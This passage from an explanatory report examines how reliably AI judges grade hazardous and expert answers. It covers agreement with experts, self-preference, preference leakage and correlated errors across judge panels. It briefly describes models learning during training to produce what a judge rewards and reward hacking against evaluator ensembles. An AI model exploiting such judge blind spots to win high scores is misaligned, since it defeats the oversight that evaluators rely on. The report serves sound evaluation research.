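On harm, GPT-4o-mini agreed more closely with the experts than with any other AI judge. That may be partly because the experts' score is an average of three people, which cancels out some of their individual quirks, while each AI judge was compared alone. On defence, four of the five judges agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini than the experts did. The samples differ, so small gaps don't mean much, but agreement among AI judges is a poor guide to their agreement with experts.

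GPT-4o-mini also scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher on harm than the other five judges did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for answers from other families. A higher harm score is worse, so this made models from the judge's own family look more dangerous.

The extra 5 or 6 points matter because the average harm scores of all twelve models lie within 8.6 points of one another. GPT-5.4 has the fifth-highest score, but it would be eighth or ninth if GPT-4o-mini had scored the GPT models as it scored the others. The defence ranking is fairly secure, but the harm ranking can't reliably separate models with similar scores. The team advises readers to consider small differences alongside the other judges' scores.

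### Newer judges on chemistry and research ideas

GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by today's standards, and stronger models seem to agree better with experts. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities, such as novelty and importance. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. The correlation with the experts was 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, so Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. These correlations don't show how large Astra's offset would be on hazardous answers.

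In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested newer judges on chemical reasoning. Ten models chose the starting concentrations for up to five experiments to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms explained a simulated reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2. Two researchers with chemistry expertise, both from the team's laboratory, graded 60 of the same pieces of reasoning without seeing the judges' scores or the models' names.

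The chemists looked at two skills: designing an experiment that would tell the remaining mechanisms apart, and predicting what would happen under each one. The table gives the rank correlations for single pieces of reasoning and for each model's average.

| What the graders scored | Between the two chemists | Between the judges and each chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions, single pieces | 0.65 | 0.59 and 0.72 |
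| Predictions, model averages | 0.94 | 0.86 and 0.92 |
| Experiment design, single pieces | 0.73 | 0.41 and 0.54 |
| Experiment design, model averages | 0.60 | 0.58 and 0.82 |

In grading predictions, the AI judges agreed with the chemists about as well as the chemists agreed with each other, but they did worse on individual experiment designs. This is probably because a grader can see from the text whether a model has made a specific prediction, but has to think through the chemistry to tell whether an experiment would distinguish between two mechanisms. The models' average design scores are too uncertain to support firm conclusions, and one judge-chemist correlation has a 95% interval from -0.12 to 0.88.

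The judges' high marks were trustworthy. Both judges gave full marks to 21 designs from the eight models that weren't themselves judges, and each chemist's average score for those designs was 1.95 out of 2. But the two judges never both gave a design zero, so the study can't show whether they recognise a bad one. That would matter in a hazard test, because evaluators may rely on low scores to conclude that a model is harmless.

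A small amount of evidence also comes from weapons specialists. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), chemical weapons experts compared 120 pairs of answers. They agreed with a judge that used comparisons 88% of the time. They agreed with a rubric-based judge 75% of the time, only slightly more often than with a rule that picked the longer answer (72%).

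### What a judge can miss in expert fields

Correlations don't explain why a judge and an expert disagree. The most useful study of the reasons is an older one from health care, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024). Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers in their own field and explained their choices, and GPT-4 did the same.

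GPT-4 chose the same answer as the experts 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, while the experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so GPT-4 was 14 and 10 points above chance, and the experts were 25 and 22 points above it. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement with the experts by four points in both cases.

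The explanations are more worrying than the percentages. Experts quickly noticed false or harmful advice, such as a confident diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked it and praised the answer for following the instructions or for its detail. It also tended to equate clarity with completeness, while the experts often preferred a shorter answer. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer judges may notice many of these errors. Overlooking them would still be a serious problem when grading a protocol, because one harmful or unworkable step can determine the whole answer's value.

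### Cyber results, but no attack write-ups

No published study seems to have compared AI judges with experts on written plans or explanations for cyberattacks. The *FUSE* team ran a small cyber pilot with three models and 16 attack scenarios, but had experts check only the chemical and biological results. The closest evidence comes from records of attacks and reports by defenders.

In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell and Harley (2025) had AI judges read the logs of AI agents carrying out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. They divided each task into smaller parts until every criterion was a yes-or-no question, then compared the judges' answers with those of human experts. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.83, which is high only if the judge finds most of the items that experts marked "yes" and rarely marks others "yes". Models that were better at using tools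 agreed more closely with the experts.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied written reports, but defensive ones. AI agents examined a copy of a hacked computer's disk, then explained what the attacker had done and how to repair the damage. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded the reports against 280 checkpoints that security experts had designed. The researchers had staged the attacks themselves, so they knew what a complete report should contain. They also compared the three judges with a security expert, but used only one, so we can't tell how much experts differ.

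Both studies tested the judge under conditions that don't hold when a model proposes a new attack. A log records what each command did, and a staged break-in has a known history. An untried plan has no log or known history, so the judge has to work out whether the steps would succeed. Good results on logs and incident reports therefore don't show that a judge can grade attack plans.

### Which answers a judge can grade reliably

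AI judges agree most with experts when the evidence is in the text itself, such as when they check whether an answer includes a listed item or makes a specific prediction. Even then, the defence results show that a judge can rank dialogues roughly correctly and still grade the failures far too leniently.

Agreement is weaker on whether a plan would work. In *InsightPro*, the experts agreed with one another least on soundness, and every AI judge also agreed with the experts least on it. Soundness was the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. A hazard grader faces the same difficulty with an untested protocol.

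It is also hard to judge how much an answer adds to public knowledge. Of the four parts of the *FUSE* harm score, the experts agreed least about innovation, which measures this. Two of them gave average scores of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, while the third averaged 9.8. The disagreement is awkward for developers because their thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

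Averages over many answers are more reliable than single scores because random errors partly cancel out. The range of errors on harm implies that the judge's scores vary around the offset with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the errors are independent, averaging 200 answers reduces the standard deviation to about 1 point. Averaging does not remove the offset or the extra points that GPT-4o-mini gave to GPT models.

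Agreement with experts also can't reveal an error that the experts share. Kuroki and colleagues ran their chemistry test again with instructions that spelled out the four steps of good reasoning. The AI judges gave all nine models in this comparison higher average scores for prediction, but the models did not clearly get better at finding the right mechanism. Changes in their accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5. The judges may have been right that the predictions were more specific, and a chemist reading the same text could well have given the same higher marks. Only the simulated experiments showed that the better-looking reasoning had not clearly produced better results.

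## What goes wrong when the judge and the tested model are from the same family?

An AI judge can share errors with the model it grades, and the risk seems greatest when one company built both. Developers have practical reasons to use a same-family judge, since their own models are at hand and the hazardous answers never have to leave the company. Outside evaluators may end up using one too, because a few companies' models do much of the grading. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite a review in which OpenAI's models were the most common judges in tests of medical AI, so an OpenAI model that takes such a test is likely to have an OpenAI judge.

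### The circularity argument

Critics object that this kind of grading is circular. Their argument has four steps:

1. The judge and the tested model learned from similar data.
2. They therefore hold many of the same false beliefs.
3. When the tested model states one of these beliefs, the judge marks it correct.
4. The judge's approval therefore adds little evidence that an answer is right.

Suppose the tested model is asked how to cook a juicy steak, and its answer recommends searing the meat first to "seal in the juices". The crust doesn't hold water in, though many cookbooks say it does. A judge trained on the same cookbooks as the tested model may well pass the answer.

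The first step is plausible but hard to check, because developers rarely disclose their training data. The second step doesn't necessarily follow, because a larger or newer model in the same family may have learned the correct explanation from a food science text that the smaller model learned less well.

The third step has the best evidence. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, general knowledge and programming questions with known solutions. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. But when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it often still chose its own. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the test, did so 86% of the time in maths and 73% in general knowledge.

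A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours itself should vote for its own wrong answers more often than for the replacements. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline set by the replacements, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some large models still showed a clear preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers 54% of its vote on average, 20 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers, although only 20 questions qualified for this comparison.

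Roytburg and colleagues' result counts against most of the alleged favouritism, but it supports the third step of the circularity argument. A judge that can't solve a problem often accepts a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Having the judge reason before it votes may help. Chen and colleagues found that this substantially reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects once they applied their baseline, and some Qwen models got worse.

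The fourth step depends on how many wrong answers the judge passes. Suppose the tested model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and two judges both pass all 70 correct answers. The first judge also passes 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so an answer it approves has a 96% chance of being right. The second judge shares many of the model's errors and passes 20 of the wrong ones, so its approval raises the chance only from 70% to 78%. But all ten answers it rejects are wrong, so even a judge that shares many of the model's errors can provide good evidence when it rejects an answer.

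If the second judge passes the same 20 errors every time, it is reliable, because its results are consistent, but not valid, because its errors are systematic. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow these two terms from the social sciences.

Supplying the missing fact remedies shared ignorance. An expert could add a rubric item that deducts points for the claim about sealing in juices, or someone could weigh steaks before and after cooking. Hiding the author's name or rewriting the answer in another style would not help. A judge from another company would help only if it had learned the correct explanation, and models from different developers share errors too.

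### Self-preference

A same-family judge can also be unfair when it has all the relevant facts. Suppose two answers both correctly advise using a thermometer and letting the steak rest. One has short headings and a closing tip, like the judge's own answers, and the other is a plain paragraph. The judge shows self-preference if it gives the first answer 9 out of 10 and the second 7 because the first looks more familiar. More information about cooking wouldn't remove this bias, but rewriting both answers in the same neutral style might.

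Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

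Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that this correlation does not prove recognition causes the preference. The study also did not control well for summary quality. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their baseline, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries. The early result is therefore weak evidence that judges favour their own bad work.

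Ansari and colleagues used much newer models and controlled for quality in a different way. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. The team compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality can't explain any difference between them.

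Each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answer higher than other judges did | Difference between its score for its own answer and other judges' scores (0 to 5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
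|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | -0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

The last column is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost all the others, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B seldom ranked its own answers near the top, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, presumably because it marks strictly, yet it ranked them more than two places higher than they did. So a same-family judge can be harsh when a developer compares scores with a threshold and still favor its own family's answers when the developer compares models.

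Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the judges' rankings with physicians' rankings, so they can't yet show which judges were more accurate. A model might occasionally be right to rank its own answer higher because it has information the other judges lack, but this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the judges with the weakest answers also favoured their own.

### Does the preference extend to relatives?

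Most same-family judges grade answers from another model in the family rather than their own. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes answers the judges had written themselves. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the family effect in *Who Judges Matters* by never letting a judge grade its own text. Judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

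The estimated bias depended heavily on whether the team accounted for answer quality. Judges' extra support for their own family over other families was 16.0 percentage points for Qwen and -0.4 for Yi, which makes Qwen seem strongly biased and Yi unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's were the worst. When the team compared the support that the same answers got from related and unrelated judges, both figures became 7.6 points. The average for the four families was 6.7 points. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect, although the two people whose labels the team used agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

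Judges seem to prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Word by word, that text was about twice as predictable to the judge as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, because something else could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred. The models in the study are also a few generations old, and 55.4% of the judges' verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. The team counted those cases as ties, which may have hidden some of the family preference.

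If familiar wording is the main cause, a judge's preference for its own output should disappear when the output contains none of its own wording. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten recent models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the models then graded the selections. Simple software could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the team controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

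Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled "your own" about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, by contrast, showing real model names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. Evaluators should still remove signs of authorship from the judge's prompt, including any place where the tested model introduces itself, but most of the self-preference in the medical study was present without any names.

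Self-preference may also explain why GPT-4o-mini gave GPT models' harmful answers 7.9 extra points in *FUSE*, which made those models look more dangerous.

### Preference leakage

A model can also learn during training to produce what a judge scores highly. Suppose a developer trains a new model on thousands of recipes that the judge wrote, all of which end with a table of cooking temperatures. The new model then adds such a table to every answer, and the judge rewards it even when the table is useless. The same could happen if the judge only chose the better of two recipes during training and usually chose the one with a table. The two models can come from different companies, so an evaluator who looks only at their names may miss the connection.

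Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge pairs of these "students" against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each judge picks its own student about 62% of the time, while the other judge picks that student only 38% of the time.

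The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The team then used the GPT and Gemini families to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers (new training on the same prompts) | 19.3% |
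| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers (new training on different prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series | 2.8% |

A shared training history predicts a judge's bias better than a shared brand does. A judge from an older series of the same family showed little bias, while a judge whose preferences had passed through an intermediate model showed almost as much as a judge that had written the training answers itself.

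The judges favoured their own students' answers without being able to recognise them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing, but a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The text therefore contained detectable traces of which student wrote it, and some of those traces raised the judges' scores.

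Removing those traces by rewriting the answers in a neutral style partly helped, cutting the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, ordinary paraphrasing did not help, but adjusting the judge's output with a set of held-out examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. The more direct remedy is to choose a judge that played no part in the tested model's training, but usually only the developer knows which judges meet that condition.

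The effect was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the large models only picked the better of two answers for training rather than writing them. This setup is closer to how a developer uses a judge to reward a model. But Li and colleagues did not test long reinforcement learning runs, in which a model gets many more chances to discover what earns a high score. A developer that uses the same judge for training and the final hazard test therefore can't assume the effect stays small.

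### The ChemCrow disagreement

An early case from chemistry shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart afterwards. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) introduced ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, such as literature search and reaction-prediction software. They compared it with GPT-4 alone on tasks that expert chemists had helped to design. A panel of chemists graded the answers, and so did a second copy of GPT-4.

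The chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers overall, especially on harder tasks. GPT-4 did better on a few easy ones, such as making a common painkiller, where it could rely on memory. The GPT-4 judge, however, rated plain GPT-4 higher on average, usually because its answers were fluent and looked complete, even though many of them contained false chemistry.

ChemCrow also ran on GPT-4, so the judge's own model had written both sets of answers, and the result is not a clear case of a model favouring itself. Self-preference could still have played a part if the tools made ChemCrow's text less typical of GPT-4. Bran and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answers. This fits the evidence equally well, since the judge had no chemistry tools to help it catch the errors. A judge from an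 unrelated family might also have been misled by the fluent answers. The chemists and the judge also had different instructions. The chemists scored the correctness of the chemistry separately, while the judge had to consider whether an answer addressed the task and whether its overall reasoning was sound.

Two more tests would have helped explain why the GPT-4 judge preferred plain GPT-4 to ChemCrow. The team could have given the judge the correct chemistry for each task. If it had then preferred ChemCrow, missing knowledge would have been the likely cause, while a continued preference for plain GPT-4 would have suggested style. The team could also have had the judge grade equally fluent wrong answers from an unrelated model. Roytburg and colleagues' later results make missing knowledge the more likely explanation, but they can't show what happened in this case.

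For hazard testing, the direction of the error matters more than its cause. Evaluators give models tools to find out how much the models could do for a skilled user. Relying on a judge like this one would have led them to conclude that the tools made the system worse, although the chemists found that the tools improved it.

### The case for a same-family judge

A same-family judge may still be the right choice if it is the most capable one available. Chen and colleagues' correlations suggest that models that are good at a task also tend to be good at judging it, and much of strong models' preference for their own answers is deserved. In maths comparisons where only one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. In the earlier example with 30 wrong answers, a related judge that passes 20 of them is better than an unrelated judge that passes 25.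 A developer should therefore compare how many known errors each judge catches rather than rule one out because of its maker.

A developer may also be unable to use another company's model as the judge, because the answers contain material it can't send to that company or because that company's safeguards block them. The developer could run an open model on its own computers instead, but that judge might be less capable.

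A strong rubric makes a same-family judge more defensible because the judge no longer has to supply the correct answer itself, as in Lin's exam experiment. With the right rubric item, even a judge that learned the myth about searing would mark the steak answer down. But a rubric helps only with errors its writers thought to include, and it may leave self-preference in place. In the medical study, judges favoured their own answers by 1.22 places with five general criteria and by 1.26 without them. More specific criteria don't fully remove self-preference either, since Ansari and colleagues also report that Pombal and colleagues (2026) found it even with objective yes-or-no rubrics.

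A developer that has to use a same-family judge can at least have outside judges regrade some of the answers and measure how much the grades differ. If the answers can't leave the company, it could run this comparison on harmless questions of similar difficulty. A large difference would show that the choice of judge affects the result. The developer would still need experts or questions with known answers to find out which judge is more accurate.

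## Does a panel of judges from different developers remove the shared errors?

A panel can outvote a mistake that one judge makes alone, but not one that most of its judges make. An evaluator might ask models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to grade every answer, then combine their scores. If the three judges fail on different answers, the two that are right will usually outvote the one that is wrong. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that voters decide independently and each is right more often than wrong.

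The panel's weakness is that its judges' errors may not be independent. For example, judges from three companies may all have learned the myth that searing meat seals in its juices, and the panel would then unanimously pass an answer that repeats it.

### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose three judges give pass-or-fail verdicts and each is wrong on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of answers, and exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%. The majority is therefore wrong on 10.4%, about half as often as a single judge.

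Now suppose all three judges misgrade the same 10% of answers and their other errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong on 20% of all answers, so it is wrong on one in nine of the other 90%. The majority is wrong on 3.4% of that 90%, or 3.1% of all answers. Adding the shared 10% gives a panel error rate of 13.1%.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if 10% of answers fool every judge |
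|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Adding more judges never brings the last column below 10%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general rule that a system which picks one of its members' answers cannot be right on questions every member gets wrong.

Researchers often summarise a panel by its effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same answers. Five judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. In the example with shared errors, r is 0.44 and the three judges are equivalent to about 1.6.

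The formula is only a rough guide, because r describes two judges at a time. Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often the whole panel fails together. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers, with r = 0.44, their majority could be wrong on anywhere from 11.1% to 28.9%. In the worst case, when one judge is wrong, usually exactly one other is too, and the majority is wrong more often than a single judge. An evaluator has to count joint failures on answers whose correct grades are known to find out which case applies.

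### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

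Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using judges from two companies may therefore be little better than using one judge.

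Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Unlike a simple correlation between errors, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

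Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. This is a problem for hazard testing because evaluators want the most capable judges available.

The same team found that an outside judge isn't necessarily neutral. Nine judges marked free-text answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. The models are now old, and the result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that similarity itself raises the scores.

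Multiple-choice questions may also understate the problem, because with dozens of models at least one is likely to guess right. Chen gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without answer options. With options, every question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on ten questions, or 12.7% (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 22.0%). Five AI judges marked the free-text answers, so a few of those failures may be marking errors. The study also tested how well models answer questions, not how well they grade. But if no available model can answer a question, a panel drawn from those models will probably struggle to spot a wrong answer, unless the rubric supplies the right one.

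### Nine judges worth two

Direct tests of judges give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The first five accounted for 90% of that effective number.

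The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the judgments counted as errors may be reasonable readings. That can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was equivalent to only 1.99 independent judges on a different task with fixed correct answers. Neither task resembles grading a long protocol, where the judges' errors could be more or less correlated.

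A panel can still be useful when it provides few effective independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every one of its members. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family provided more independent information than adding a new prompt.

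Judges with a very different design can share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted grade. In the 84 cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, three judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated its wrong grade 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 94.8% of the time. For a second model of Jev's type, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

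Some of these grades may not be errors. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The raters had also read the benchmarks' original instructions, while the judges worked from rewritten rubrics, so the judges may have missed unwritten conventions that the raters followed. Missing those conventions would still matter in a hazard test, because a panel can't recover a standard that the experts never wrote down.

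### Another developer or a better judge?

Choosing judges from different families makes their errors less correlated, but it may barely reduce the number of faulty answers that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this outcome false agreement. If both judges pass a share p of faulty answers, the share that both pass is:

false agreement = p² + r × p(1 − p)

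If two judges each pass 20% of faulty answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both pass 9.8% of the faulty answers. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering the rate at which each judge passes faulty answers to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so a modest gain in accuracy can reduce shared errors more than using judges from different developers.

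Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, using 15 open models from five families. The models judged fixed claims as true or false. Most of the results come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity rather than from its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

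The rise came partly from two relatively inaccurate models that were the only ones from their families, so they appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator learns much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who developed the models. Kohli likewise found the highest error correlation, 0.60, between models from two different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

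### Why agreement does not show that a verdict is correct

In the three-judge example, a unanimous verdict would be wrong 1.5% of the time if the judges' errors were independent. If 10% of answers fool all three judges, it would be wrong 13.8% of the time. The evaluator sees three matching votes in both cases. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent errors would have made that about 0.02%.

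The scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share equally. Suppose three judges give an answer 50, 55 and 60, and a persuasive but false claim then raises each score by 20. The new scores are 70, 75 and 80, so the judges disagree as much as before. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves more generally that, without outside information or further assumptions, neither the scores nor their spread can identify an error common to all the judges.

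Repeated agreement from one model is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate.

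### Finding shared errors without an answer key

An evaluator can find some shared errors by asking each judge about a claim and its opposite separately, for example "this recipe makes one litre of solution" and "this recipe does not make one litre of solution". If two judges accept both statements, the evaluator knows they have both accepted a false one, without needing to know which it is. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate of such cases the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

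The floor misses errors where both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as a correct verdict. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text verdicts, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. A judge trained to avoid contradictions would lower the floor without necessarily making fewer shared errors.

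The team also trained a detector to pick out false agreements from the models' internal activity. Given one false agreement and one correct agreement, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar data. On new datasets this fell to about 65%, and in some combinations to below the 50% expected from guessing. Reading two models together had no advantage over reading the better one alone. The best results came from probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial judges.

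Another approach estimates the judges' shared error by comparing their grades with outside measurements, which may themselves be imperfect. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) gives a formula for this estimate. The formula assumes that a single common factor accounts for all the errors the judges share, and the data cannot confirm that assumption.

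### Ways to combine the scores

Which mistakes remain depends on the rule used. The table shows the results of four rules for the three-judge example with shared errors. It assumes that judges are as likely to fail a correct answer as to pass a faulty one, and that experts are always right.

| Rule | Faulty answers passed | Correct answers failed | Answers experts must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 13.1% | 13.1% | None |
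| Pass only if all three judges pass it | 10.1% | 36.8% | None |
| Pass if any judge passes it | 36.8% | 10.1% | None |
| Experts settle every split vote | 10.1% | 10.1% | 26.7% |

No voting rule gets the panel's error rate below 10%, because 10% of answers fool every judge. More elaborate voting helps little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equally accurate group of independent judges.

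The mean suits numerical scores because it reduces random variation and evens out differences in strictness, but it doesn't remove bias that all the judges share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes about as much bias as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Random variation falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the average looks precise but is almost as biased as one evaluator. A median protects against one extreme score, but it doesn't remove shared errors either.

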